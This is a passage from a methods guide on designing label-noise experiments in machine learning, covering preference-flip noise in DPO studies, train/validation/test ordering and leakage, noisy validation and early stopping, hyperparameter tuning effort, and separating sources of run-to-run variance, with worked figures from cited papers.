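Accuracy and win rate can change very differently. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the preference labels lowered accuracy by five points and win rate by 53 points. On UltraFeedback, the win rate recovered when 30% of the labels were flipped, while accuracy kept falling towards chance.

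Xu and colleagues' own method, FA-DPO, kept its accuracy at 70.8% and 98.8% on the two data sets with 40% of the pairs flipped. The kind of noise helps explain this. They scored each pair with a formula based on features such as answer length and flipped every pair whose score passed a threshold, so all the flips fell among pairs with similar features, where the records were consistently wrong. FA-DPO estimates each pair's flip probability from the answer lengths, so it had a pattern to find. Independent random flips have no such pattern, and testing FA-DPO on them would show how much of its advantage remains.

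Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, used flip rates of 0, 30 and 60%, which they called no, low and high noise. At 60%, most of the preferences are reversed. On UltraFeedback, plain DPO's win rate against the data set's preferred answers was 43.8%, 36.2% and 27.0% at the three rates. Three versions of their robust method scored 33.3 to 35.2% at the low rate, all below plain DPO, and 28.0 to 29.0% at the high rate, all above it. A method that learns less from its data has an advantage when most of that data is reversed, and one that learned nothing might do best. The comparison leaves out the model before preference training, so it doesn't test this.

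### When the score rises with noise

Kim and colleagues also trained models to plan health workers' calls to mothers. With 30% flips, the average reward under plain DPO rose from 5,465 to 5,707, and it rose for every other trained method too. They suggest that the original preferences, which came from a language model, were already noisy and that the extra noise kept the models from overfitting. Their description of the noise suggests how this could happen. They mix each preference probability with that of the opposite preference, so 90% becomes 66%. A method that trains directly on these probabilities gets weaker preferences rather than wrong records, and softening labels in this way is a standard remedy for overfitting. The gains could also be due to chance, since the tables give no measure of spread and plain DPO's win rate on the same task fell from 15.4% to 13.8%.

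Xu and colleagues' win rate on UltraFeedback rises from 56.4% to 64.7%, which is too much for sampling error to explain, because 1,000 prompts give a standard error of only about 1.5 points. The rise could still come from variation between training runs, because the only repetition they describe is five random draws of test pairs for the accuracy figures. Testing this would require retraining with new seeds and new noise masks.

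The judge's verdicts may also reflect something other than the recorded preference. Xu and colleagues' flips depended partly on length, so the flips may have changed the length of the model's answers, and language models used as judges often favour longer answers. Comparing answer lengths at each noise rate, or using a length-corrected win rate, would test this explanation.

The choice of baseline can also mislead. Luo and colleagues report that their method's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30%, and that it was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels. The comparison with DPO changes both the method and the data, so it doesn't measure the effect of the noise.

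A no-signal control can show when the labels aren't responsible for a score. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) added a second kind of label, which records which of two preferences is stronger. One version of the method, which compares every preference with two weaker ones, reached a test accuracy of 80.0%, against 71.2% for plain DPO, over six seeds. Chittepu and colleagues then flipped 10, 30 and 50% of the new labels. At 50% the labels carry no information about strength, yet this version's accuracy rose slightly. They concluded that the gain may come mainly from how the method selects its comparisons. The win rate did fall, so the labels contributed to the quality of the model's answers.

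This control removed only the information about strength. The records of which answer won each pair remained correct, so accuracy could stay high. An experimenter has to decide which part of the signal a control should remove, then check that it removes only that part.

Chittepu and colleagues also ran a test in which close comparisons were more likely to be flipped, controlled by a "temperature" from 1 to 16. Accuracy and win rates held steady or rose slightly, and the team called the method robust to this noise. But at temperature 16, their formula keeps the correct label only 56% of the time even when the two preferences differ in strength by four points. Many of the labels must have been nearly random, so the steady accuracy may be another sign that accuracy hardly depends on the labels.

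### A checklist

- **Audit a sample.** Draw at least 100 damaged records at random and have someone check whether they are wrong, without relying on the program that made them. Do the same for 100 untouched records. If *n* records contain no mistakes, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*. After any change to the checking procedure, draw a new sample.
- **Report the measured rate and the unit.** State whether the errors affect recorded answers, all rewards for a question or single responses. For rewards, give false acceptances and false rejections separately, measured on the model's own responses at the start and end of training.
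- **Include a no-signal control.** For preferences, flip 50% of the records. For rewards, use coin tosses, and add a run that rewards only the required format. Show the untrained model's score beside them.
- **Separate noise from reversal.** Keep flip rates below 50% in a test of robustness, and label anything higher as a test of misleading data.
- **Use tests and models that can expose a false gain.** Score on questions published after the model's training data, and repeat the main comparison on a second family of models.

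## Splitting the data and choosing settings without clean labels

A carefully built noise mask is of little use if the experiment's other steps run in the wrong order, or if the experimenter uses clean labels to make a decision that a real user would have to make without them. Someone who trains on dirty records still has to choose a tree depth, a learning rate or when to stop training, and usually has only dirty records to base those choices on.

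### The order of operations

For the 1,000 loans, a safe order is:

1. Find duplicate records, then divide the rows into training, validation and test parts, with all copies of a record in the same part.
2. Compute from the training rows any preprocessing that doesn't use the values about to be damaged, such as the mean and standard deviation for rescaling income when only the labels will be flipped.
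3. Corrupt the training rows. Corrupt the validation rows with the same recipe, unless the eventual user would have clean ones.
4. Train with each candidate setting and pick one on the validation rows.
5. Score the chosen model once, on the clean test rows.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) splits the data, corrupts the labels and scores the model in this order. Each change to this order has a different effect.

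Corrupting labels before splitting the data puts wrong labels in the test part and makes the amount of noise in the training part vary. If the experimenter flips exactly 200 of the 1,000 labels and then draws 600 training rows, those rows contain 120 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. This order is harmless when a separate test set already exists. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, corrupted the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and then set 5,000 of them aside for validation, so that both parts would have the same noise. They left the official test images out of this process.

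Preprocessing before splitting leaks information from the test rows. The leak is usually tiny for rescaling but can be large for steps that use the labels. Suppose a dataset has 100 rows with coin-toss labels and 1,000 columns of coin tosses, so no column has any real relation to the labels. The column that agrees best with the labels will still match about 66 of them by luck. If the experimenter picks that column using all 100 rows, the lucky matches fall in both the training and test parts, and a model that copies the column scores about 66% on the test rows instead of 50%.

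A subtler leak occurs when a step uses the clean training labels before they are corrupted. If an experimenter picks the ten most predictive columns and then flips 20% of the labels, the learner gets help that no user would have. Every step that uses labels has to come after the flips. Similarly, when the inputs are damaged, the learner should compute means and standard deviations from the damaged columns. The clean columns should be used only to set the size of the noise.

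Generating the noise can itself leak information about the test images into the training labels. LNMBench, a medical-image benchmark by Ma and colleagues, creates instance-dependent noise by training a network on the clean test images and drawing each wrong training label from that network's probabilities. The effect of the leak is probably small, but training this network on other images would remove it. The method also draws each image's error probability at random around the chosen noise rate, so the image's content affects which wrong label it gets but not how likely it is to get one.

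Duplicates across the parts distort the degradation curve, and the distortion is easy to mistake for a lack of robustness. Suppose a tenth of the test rows have an exact copy among the training rows, and the learner memorises its training labels. It gets all the copied rows right when the labels are clean but only 60% of them right at 40% noise. If its accuracy on the other rows falls from 80% to 70%, its total accuracy falls from 82% to 69%, so it appears to lose 13 points instead of 10. Duplicates between the training and validation parts cause a different problem when the noise follows a rule. Both copies then get the same wrong label, so memorising it raises the validation score.

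### What noisy test labels measure

In the loan example, reversing a fifth of the test labels would make a model with 90% accuracy appear only 74% accurate. With symmetric noise over K classes, a wrong prediction matches a wrong label only one time in K − 1. If a share *r* of the test labels is wrong and the model is right about a share *a* of the rows, its measured accuracy is therefore

(1 − *r*)*a* + *r*(1 − *a*)/(K − 1).

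Each point of true accuracy adds only 1 − *r*K/(K − 1) points to this figure. A true gap of five points between two models shrinks as follows:

| Wrong test labels | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 classes | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 classes | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 classes | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

An experimenter who knows *r* can solve the formula for *a*, but this magnifies the sampling error along with the gap. For a two-class model with 84% accuracy, estimating the true accuracy from labels with 40% noise takes about 46 times as many test rows as estimating it equally well from clean labels, so matching 200 clean rows takes about 9,100 noisy ones.

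With enough rows, noisy labels at least rank the models in the same order as clean labels would. Toner and Storkey derived the same linear relation between clean and noisy accuracy and checked it on handwritten digits with 36% symmetric noise, where a network's accuracies after each pass through the data fell almost exactly on the line. They also proved that only symmetric noise, at a rate that keeps the true class the most likely label, preserves the best model in every possible set of models and data.

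Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, give an example of how other noise can reverse the order. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR10H, a set of photographs with about 51 human labels each, after adding 40% instance-dependent noise to the training and validation labels:

| Accuracy (%) | Noisy labels | Clean labels | Noisy labels, by the formula |
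| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-supervised pre-training | 46.5 | 65.8 | 41.0 |
| Co-Teaching | 45.9 | 69.9 | 43.3 |

The last column gives the agreement with the noisy labels that the formula for symmetric noise predicts from each model's clean accuracy. Both models agreed with the noisy labels more often than that, the pre-trained one by 5.5 points and Co-Teaching by 2.6, probably because both had learned some of the errors in the training labels and the validation labels contained errors of the same kind. Reproducing those errors raises a model's score on noisy labels, and here it raised the pre-trained model's score enough to hide Co-Teaching's real lead of four points. The pre-trained model's 0.6-point lead on the noisy labels could be luck, but it is far from the 2.3-point lead that Co-Teaching would have had under symmetric noise.

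### Whether validation labels should be clean

Nearly everyone who injects noise agrees that the test labels should be clean, but there is disagreement about the validation labels. In an experiment with injected noise, clean validation labels take no extra work to obtain, and they make it less likely that a good method loses because of one unlucky choice of settings. According to Chen and colleagues, many experimenters on CIFAR-10 tune on its 10,000 clean test images.

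Choosing settings with clean validation labels is open to objection because a method for noisy labels is supposed to work where clean labels are missing. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tune their classifiers on noisy validation data because a clean set would have to be labelled by hand. A user with thousands of verified labels could also train on them, which might help more than any robust method. Clean validation labels also tend to favour methods with many sensitive settings, since these benefit most from reliable tuning.

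Some methods also receive other information that a bank does not have, and this attracts less attention. The versions of Co-Teaching in LNMBench use the known noise rate to decide how many examples to keep, which Ma and colleagues themselves list as a reason why such methods have limited practical value. Toner and Storkey gave two of their loss functions the true transition matrix, except where the noise varied within a class.

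The way settings are chosen is part of the learner, so a learner tuned on clean validation labels differs from one tuned without them and supports a different claim. With clean labels, "84% accurate at 20% noise" becomes "84% accurate at 20% noise, given 200 verified loans". The most informative design chooses settings on noisy validation labels for the main result, then repeats the choice on clean ones to show how much the verified labels helped. If the bank can verify only 200 loans in total, they are better used for the test.

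### When noisy validation labels are enough

Chen and colleagues proved that accuracy on noisy labels can be a sound guide under three assumptions:

- The chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class.
- In every class, the true label stays more common than any single wrong one.
- Some classifier within the learner's reach gets every clean label right.

The perfect classifier then also has the highest accuracy on the noisy labels, equal to one minus the noise rate. The argument uses the transition matrix T. A model that assigns an example of class *i* to class *i* agrees with its recorded label with probability T<sub>ii</sub>. A model that assigns it to class *j* agrees with probability T<sub>ij</sub>, which is smaller. Every mistake therefore costs at least *g*, the smallest difference between a diagonal entry and another entry in its row, and so

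clean error ≤ (highest possible noisy accuracy − the model's noisy accuracy) / *g*.

With 40% symmetric noise on ten classes, the ceiling is 60% and *g* is 0.56. A model that reaches 55% accuracy on noisy labels therefore has a clean error of at most 9%. With 40% pair-flip noise, *g* is only 0.2, and the same score implies only that the clean error is below 25%.

This guarantee covers only models close to the ceiling. Noisy labels can still put two models further below it in the wrong order, even when the first two assumptions hold. Suppose 400 loans in 1,000 are defaults, and clerks record 40% of defaults as repaid but make no other errors. The ceiling is then 84%. One model predicts "repaid" for 200 of the defaults and gets everything else right, so its clean accuracy is 80%. Each mistake reduces its expected number of agreements with the noisy labels by only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it also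 scores 80% on those labels. Another model predicts "default" for 100 repaid loans and gets everything else right, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Each of its mistakes loses a full agreement, so it scores 74% on the noisy labels. An experimenter who trusts the noisy labels will pick the worse model. The third assumption also fails for loans, because two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes.

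A finite validation set adds sampling error. Chen and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model's accuracy on the whole noisy population is no more than √(ln(1/δ)/2*n*) below its accuracy on *n* noisy validation rows. For 1,000 rows and δ = 0.01, the bound is 4.8 points. They describe this as very tight, but it applies only to one model fixed in advance. For the best of 50 candidates, the standard correction raises it to 6.5 points. The bound is also in points of noisy accuracy. For two classes with 40% symmetric noise, 4.8 points of noisy accuracy correspond to 24 points of clean accuracy. With 200 validation loans and 20% noise, the bound is 10.7 points of noisy accuracy, or 18 of clean accuracy. Real errors are usually smaller than these worst-case bounds, but a small noisy validation set can't separate settings that differ by two or three points.

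The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Chen and colleagues' network had a test accuracy of 74.2% at the end of ordinary training and 90.1% at the epoch (pass through the training data) with the best score on noisy validation images. With Patrini's flips between similar classes at a nominal 40%, the figures were 79.5% and 89.1%. These results show that noisy validation is better than none. Chen and colleagues compared it with clean validation on Clothing1M, a set of shop photographs with real label errors. Choosing the epoch on 14,000 clean labels gave 69.0%, and 14,000 noisy ones gave 69.1%. But the last epoch was only about a point worse, so a poor choice would have lowered accuracy only slightly.

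Toner and Storkey compared early stopping on noisy validation labels with early stopping on clean ones, using ten noisy data sets, six loss functions and three runs for each combination. They stopped training when validation accuracy had not improved for ten epochs. They counted noisy stopping as doing as well as clean stopping if it scored higher or if the two ranges of mean plus or minus standard deviation overlapped, which happened in 93% of the 60 combinations. This criterion is lenient with only three runs. On a set of handwritten characters, one loss averaged 53.9% with noisy stopping and 75.1% with clean stopping, but the ranges overlap because the noisy runs had a standard deviation of 27.9. Most of the other pairs are within a point or two of each other, and the overall finding doesn't depend on such cases.

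The clearest failure in the study involves decision trees. With 42% pair-flip noise, the tree depth with the best noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18 points below that of the best depth. For a neural network on the same data, the noisy and clean scores peaked at almost the same epoch. Toner and Storkey say that their theory doesn't explain why networks do so well. Perhaps successive epochs of one network make similar kinds of mistakes, so their noisy scores remain comparable, while shallow and deep trees fail on different classes, as the two loan models do. If so, noisy labels are safer for choosing when to stop training a network than for choosing between a network and a tree. Even for networks, the two scores stopped agreeing as soon as there was enough noise to make a wrong label more common than the right one.

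### Which epoch to report

A network trained on noisy labels usually improves at first, then gets worse as it memorises the errors. The reported accuracy can therefore depend more on the choice of epoch than on the method. Ma and colleagues report three test accuracies for every method in LNMBench: the highest at any epoch, the accuracy at the epoch with the best noisy validation score, and the average over the last epochs. The table shows some of them for PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, with 50% injected noise, and for DRTiD, a set of eye photographs labelled by community health workers and checked by experts. SCE is symmetric cross-entropy, the robust loss from the earlier comparison with α-MAE.

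| Accuracy (%) | Best test epoch | Noisy validation | Last epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PathMNIST, symmetric: ordinary training | 93.8 | 93.0 | 52.3 |
| PathMNIST, symmetric: SCE | 94.6 | 94.3 | 58.8 |
| PathMNIST, symmetric: Co-Teaching | 92.8 | 87.7 | 82.8 |
| PathMNIST, instance-dependent: ordinary training | 76.6 | 76.3 | 56.5 |
| PathMNIST, instance-dependent: SCE | 90.4 | 90.4 | 56.2 |
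| PathMNIST, instance-dependent: Co-Teaching | 91.9 | 89.6 | 86.5 |
| DRTiD: ordinary training | 61.5 | 59.4 | 46.4 |
| DRTiD: SCE | 58.9 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| DRTiD: Co-Teaching | 48.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 |

Under symmetric noise, Co-Teaching beats ordinary training by 31 points at the end of training but loses to it by five points when the epoch is chosen using noisy validation data. Co-Teaching's validation figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of five points over three seeds. On DRTiD, SCE beats ordinary training by ten points in the last column and loses by four in the middle column. Ma and colleagues base their overall ranking on the last five epochs, so it mostly favors methods that don't need early stopping. That property is useful, but a user with a few hundred noisy rows to spare can get much of the benefit by stopping ordinary training in time.

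The same applies to the improvement that Ma and colleagues propose. Combined with DISC, a method that sorts and relabels examples during training, it scores 57.2% on DRTiD in the last epochs, 11 points above ordinary training. When epochs are chosen on noisy validation data for both, it scores 58.2%, a point below ordinary training.

The best test epoch is the least defensible of the three figures, because it uses the test labels to choose the model. If 50 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 86% on 200 test rows. Successive checkpoints make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always in the method's favour. The bias is worst when there is little to learn. With 90% symmetric noise on nine classes, an example keeps its true label 10% of the time and gets each wrong label 11.25% of the time, so every wrong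 label is slightly more likely than the true one. In this setting CoDis, a relative of Co-Teaching, scored 24.5% at its best test epoch, which looks like learning because guessing gives 11%, but it scored 2.3% at the epoch chosen on noisy validation data.

Small differences between LNMBench's three figures may be unreliable. Within a single run, no epoch can score higher on the test data than the best epoch, but on blood-cell images with 50% noise, DivideMix scores 85.0% at its "best" epoch and 90.5% at the epoch chosen on validation data. Either the figures come from different runs or some of them are wrong.

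The figure from noisy validation data is the right one to report first, because a user could make the same choice. The average over the last epochs is worth reporting beside it, because it shows what happens when nobody stops the training in time.

The learner can't train on rows held out for validation. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid this loss with a method called Label Wave. After each epoch, it counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the last epoch. The count falls while the network learns general patterns and rises when the network begins to fit the wrong labels, because fitting them disturbs its predictions for other examples. Label Wave smooths the count over a few epochs and selects the model from the epoch where the smoothed count reaches its first low point.

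On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, ordinary training stopped by Label Wave reached 81.6% accuracy. Stopping on a noisy validation set gave 80.3% when the set took 5% of the training data and 77.4% when it took 30%. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 51.0%, 49.7% and 43.7%. Most of Label Wave's advantage over the large validation sets therefore comes from the extra training data. An experimenter could recover some of that advantage by using the held-out rows to choose the number of epochs and then retraining on all the data, but these comparisons don't include that method. Label Wave can replace validation data for choosing an epoch within a run, but not for comparing settings, because the number of changed predictions depends on the learning rate and the type of model.

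### Equal effort on settings

LNMBench runs each method with the optimiser and learning rate originally recommended for it. Most of these settings were chosen for everyday photographs, and some will suit medical images better than others, so the comparison may not be fair.

Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, measured how much such choices matter. They compared 13 methods for learning from "crowds", where several paid annotators label the same examples and often disagree. Each method got 50 combinations of settings. For each combination, they split the training data into five parts, trained on four and scored on the fifth, in turn. The winning combination was then trained on all the training data from five different random starts and scored on clean test labels. Across 35 data sets, this took 116,025 training runs. (The 35 are seven versions each of five collections, so they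 are less varied than the number suggests.)

On a set of news articles, tuning on clean labels moved the method that ranked first with default settings down to fifth, and the ninth-ranked method up to first. Default settings did consistently badly for every method across all the data sets. Settings tuned separately for each data set, using clean labels and an ordinary classifier, also did badly, so good settings for ordinary training don't carry over to the robust methods. Tuning on clean labels was the most reliable choice, but tuning on noisy labels came fairly close. Even the simplest version, which treats the annotators' majority vote as the truth, was much better than no tuning. Averaging the rankings from several noisy criteria was better still.

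Some of the gain from tuning may reflect weak defaults. Herde and colleagues took the method-specific defaults from the original papers, but the general ones, such as using no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), came from a programming library. They don't report how the methods would rank if all the settings came from the original papers.

They also reviewed 15 earlier comparisons in the same field. Nine describe no systematic search for settings. Only two tuned every method on every data set, and both used clean labels. Many published rankings may therefore reflect the settings as much as the methods.

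Giving each learner 50 tries only roughly equalises the tuning effort. In crowd-hpo, the majority-vote baseline has five settings to tune and one of the newer methods has eight, so 50 tries cover the baseline's options more thoroughly. Tries can also differ in computing time. Researchers should tune ordinary training as carefully as the new method, and report the number of tries, the ranges searched, the labels used to choose the settings and the total computing time.

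The experimenter must also decide whether to choose settings again at each noise rate. Keeping the settings from clean data shows what happens when errors go unnoticed. Choosing again shows how well the whole learner copes, including its way of finding settings. Most claims of robustness are about the whole learner, so the search should be repeated for every combination of split and noise rate. With 50 tries, five parts and one final fit, that is 251 fits per combination, or 12,550 for ten splits and five noise rates. This is feasible for 1,000 loans but not for a large network. A reasonable compromise for a large network is to tune on one split at each noise rate, use those settings on the other splits and report having done so.

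### Types of split

Data are usually split at random, which requires shuffling them first because many files are sorted by class or date. A random split leaves the number of rare cases in the test set to chance. If 50 of 1,000 loans are fraudulent, a random test set of 200 will usually contain between 5 and 15 of them. A *stratified* split fixes the number at 10 by dividing each class separately. Stratifying should use the original labels, which is another reason to split before corrupting the data.

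A *grouped* split puts related rows in the same part. The Kaggle collection behind one of LNMBench's data sets has 88,702 photographs of 44,351 patients, one for each eye. In a random 80:20 split, about 80% of the test photographs would show a patient whose other eye is in the training part. A network that recognised patients could score well without having learned much about the disease. Grouped splits can also keep each borrower's loans together, or exact and near-duplicates.

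A *standard* split is one that the makers of a data set fixed in advance, such as the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It makes results comparable across papers, but it can't be used to measure how results vary from one split to another. Years of competition on the same test examples also favour methods that happen to suit those examples.

Researchers in language processing have argued about what should replace the standard split, and Larson and Shah (2026) summarise the exchange in *Splytters*. Gorman and Bedrick argued in 2019 that standard splits produce misleading rankings and that experimenters should draw new random splits. Søgaard and colleagues replied in 2021 that random splits are too easy, because the test examples resemble the training examples, and proposed making the two parts as different as possible. The positions are compatible, since new random splits address the luck of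 a single division and deliberately hard splits test whether a model works on unfamiliar data.

Larson and Shah's software library offers 31 ways of splitting, including many hard ones. They fine-tuned two networks on 400,000 scanned documents, one of which uses only the page image while the other also uses the text and layout. The table gives their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class):

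| Test part | Image only | Image, text and layout | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 90.6 | 94.9 | 4.3 |
| Farthest from the average document | 70.7 | 83.0 | 12.3 |
| Whole clusters of similar documents | 66.3 | 80.0 | 13.7 |
| Closest to the average document | 94.7 | 97.0 | 2.3 |

The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the networks ranges from 2 to 14 points. Stratifying, by contrast, changed the scores in the text experiments by at most half a point compared with plain random splits. Those text collections had more than 1,000 rows, and stratifying matters more when a class has only a few rows.

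A test set can also differ greatly from the training set without being hard. One method of splitting a set of film reviews separated short sentences from long ones so cleanly that a classifier could tell the two parts apart almost perfectly. The tested model's accuracy didn't fall, though, because it handled both lengths about equally well.

Some hard splits concentrate label noise in the test part. One of the hardest in the library groups similar examples and starts the test part with those whose label differs from the majority of their group. Mislabelled rows fit that description. In a group of 100 similar loans, of which 90 were repaid and 10 were not, flipping 20% of the labels in each class produces 26 recorded defaults, 18 of them wrong. If the experimenter splits the data after corrupting it, about 70% of the test labels drawn from these defaults will be errors. On a collection of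 news stories, this kind of split lowered accuracy by 33 points without any injected noise, and some of that drop may come from labels that were already wrong.

The choice between random and hard splits depends on the intended use. If the bank's next borrowers will resemble its past ones, a random split grouped by borrower is the right test. If the bank plans to lend in a new region or in a different economy, a test set from a held-out region or the most recent years more closely resembles the loans the model will be used on. Chemists similarly train on past compounds and test on later ones. A hard split needs its own score at 0% noise, because the model will lose accuracy on unfamiliar loans even with perfect labels.

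## Deciding what to repeat and how often

"Ten runs" can mean ten divisions of the loans, ten noise masks on one division, or ten trainings of a network on identical data. Each design produces a mean and a plus-or-minus figure, but the plus-or-minus figures can differ by a factor of four or more, and the smallest usually comes from the least informative design.

### What can change between two runs

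Two runs of the same learner at the same noise rate can differ in:

- the split;
- the noise mask;
- the initial weights, if the learner is a neural network;
- the order of the training examples, and other random steps such as cropping images;
- the search for settings, which may try other candidates or settle on a different winner.

One seed often controls several sources of variation. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* uses the run seed to set the noise mask, the random subset of images, the initial weights and the data order. Its standard deviations are therefore useful for judging the total spread from all four, but they can't show how much each contributes. The auxiliary networks that score the images have fixed seeds, so the standard deviations leave out any variation from them.

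Different seeds can produce the same data split. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) holds out a fifth of the five to ten problems in each of three domains, and two of its three seeds produced identical held-out sets. Results for those two seeds differ by 1.5 points because of randomness in training. The third seed, with other problems held out, gives a result 11.0 points away. Comparing the saved test rows across seeds takes a minute and reveals any duplicate splits.

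### A worked example

Suppose a learner's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between splits, 1 point between masks on the same split, and 0.5 points between initialisations on the same split and mask. This is a *nested* design, in which each split has its own masks and each mask its own initialisations. If all the draws are independent, the variance of the mean is

σ²<sub>split</sub>/S + σ²<sub>mask</sub>/(SM) + σ²<sub>init</sub>/(SMI),

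for S splits, M masks per split and I initialisations per mask. Its square root is the standard error. Here are four ways to spend ten runs:

| Ten runs | Actual standard error | Standard error the visible spread suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 splits, each with a new mask and initialisation | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 splits, 2 masks on each | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 1 split, 10 masks | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| 1 split, 1 mask, 10 initialisations | 2.24 | 0.16 |

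With ten masks on one split, the runs have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 points, and dividing by √10 gives an apparent standard error of 0.35. But all ten runs share the effect of that split, which averaging can't remove. The actual standard error is √(4 + 1.25/10) = 2.03, almost six times as large.

The formula assumes independent draws, but splits of one finite data set are not independent because they share rows. The true figure for ten fresh splits is therefore somewhat above 0.72.

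For a fixed number of runs, drawing everything afresh each time gives the most precise mean. Repeating masks within a split is useful only for estimating how much variance each source contributes. With four masks on each of five splits, the average variance within splits should be about 1.25, and the variance of the five split means should be about 4 + 1.25/4 = 4.31. Subtracting 1.25/4 from the variance of the means leaves about 4, the variance due to the splits.

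### Crossed designs and paired runs

A *crossed* design pairs every split with every mask. The experimenter prepares five masks for all 1,000 loans and, in each run, applies only the part that falls on training rows. Crossing five splits with five masks takes 25 runs and gives a standard error of √(4/5 + 1/5 + 0.25/25) = 1.00, against 0.46 for 25 runs that each draw everything anew. But crossing separates the effect of the splits from that of the masks and, with more than one run per combination, also shows whether some masks do harm only on some splits.

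*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate four sources of variation in the scores of agents trained with 30 seeds and tested on a set of game maps: differences between seeds, differences between maps, how well particular seeds suit particular maps, and chance differences when the same agent replays the same map. The estimates show whether more seeds, more maps or more plays would reduce the error most. Variation between maps adds to the error only if the claim covers maps outside the test, and the same is true of test images.

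Learners should always be crossed with the other factors, so that every learner gets the same splits and masks. The experimenter can then compute the difference between learners in each of these *paired* runs. If two learners with the standard deviations above are run on independently drawn splits and masks, their difference has a standard deviation of √(2 × 5.25) = 3.2 points. If splits and masks affect both learners equally, pairing reduces that to √(2 × 0.25) = 0.7 points.

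Real learners often share much of these effects, but not all. In *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022) ran every combination of ten splits and ten training seeds on a bike-rental dataset. For every learner, the same three splits gave the lowest errors and the same one gave the highest.

Pairing can also help with language models. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a new method, VEPO, on maths problems, using the same three seeds for both. With the smaller of two models, GRPO averaged 48.4 (standard deviation 0.46) and VEPO 50.6 (0.60). If the runs were independent, the differences between the methods would have a standard deviation of 0.76. The actual differences were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1, with a standard deviation of 0.17. With the larger model, pairing reduced the standard deviation of the differences from 0.59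 to 0.26. Three pairs give only a rough estimate of the benefit, but pairing required no extra runs.

Koyun (2026), in *Moment-Guided Optimizers for Noisy Deep Learning*, gave every optimiser (the rule that updates a network's weights) the same noisy CIFAR-10 labels under each seed. The noise came from redrawing 40% of the labels over all ten classes, which left about 36% wrong. A modified optimiser averaged 75.0% accuracy against 73.6% for its baseline, AdamW, and scored higher in all eight pairs. All the runs used the same division into training and validation images, so averaging them evens out chance differences in the label noise and the training, but not in that division. The pairing makes the 1.4-point gain over AdamW convincing, but the older optimiser SGD scored 78.4% in the same experiment, so the modified optimiser was not the best choice.

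### Which source is largest

The standard reference is *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), in which Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues studied five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and predicting how strongly short protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each task, they changed one source of randomness 200 times and kept the others fixed.

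Resampling the data caused the most variation. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and data order caused about as much as initial weights. Half the variance is still 71% of the standard deviation, so the effect of initialisation was far from negligible. Each of three hyperparameter search methods was also repeated 20 times, with up to 200 tries per search. On average, the searches added about as much variance as the initial weights.

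They also tested searching for settings once and then repeating only the training. Across 100 runs, changing only the initial weights never gave a more precise mean than two complete, independent repetitions would have. Changing everything except the search gave a mean as precise as that from 2 to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. This took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the search every time.

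The split also matters more than the training seed on larger tables. Raste and colleagues compared 50 splits with 50 training seeds on four of them. On California house prices, the middle half of a random forest's errors spanned 0.0155 across splits and 0.0017 across training seeds. For a neural network, which has more random steps, the figures were 0.0158 and 0.0050. On a million mortgages, a random forest's AUC still ranged over 1.8 points across splits, compared with 0.1 across training seeds. Only 1% of those mortgages were in trouble, so a 20% test set had about 2,000 positive cases.

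Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds and tested every run on the same images. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) casts doubt on that. It estimates that when networks train to convergence, the variance in accuracy between runs is about 20 times smaller on new images than on a fixed test set. A lucky seed mostly produces a network that happens to classify those particular test images correctly. Picking the best seed is therefore bad practice, because most of the apparent gain would vanish on other images.

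These studies leave out the noise mask, which determines which labels are corrupted. Their ranking of the sources of variation also comes from clean data and may not hold at the highest noise levels, because heavy label noise can make training erratic. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained the language model Llama-2 with 40% of labels flipped, using three extra seeds. One run lost nothing, one lost 11% and one collapsed.

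### The floor set by the test rows

Much of the variation between splits comes from the limited number of test rows. If a model is right about a share *a* of all cases, its accuracy on *n* random test rows has a standard error of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). For a model with 85% accuracy:

| Test rows | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error, in points | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

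Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula matched the variation they saw when resampling the data in their three classification tasks. In the worked example, test parts of about 320 rows would be enough to explain the full 2-point variation between splits.

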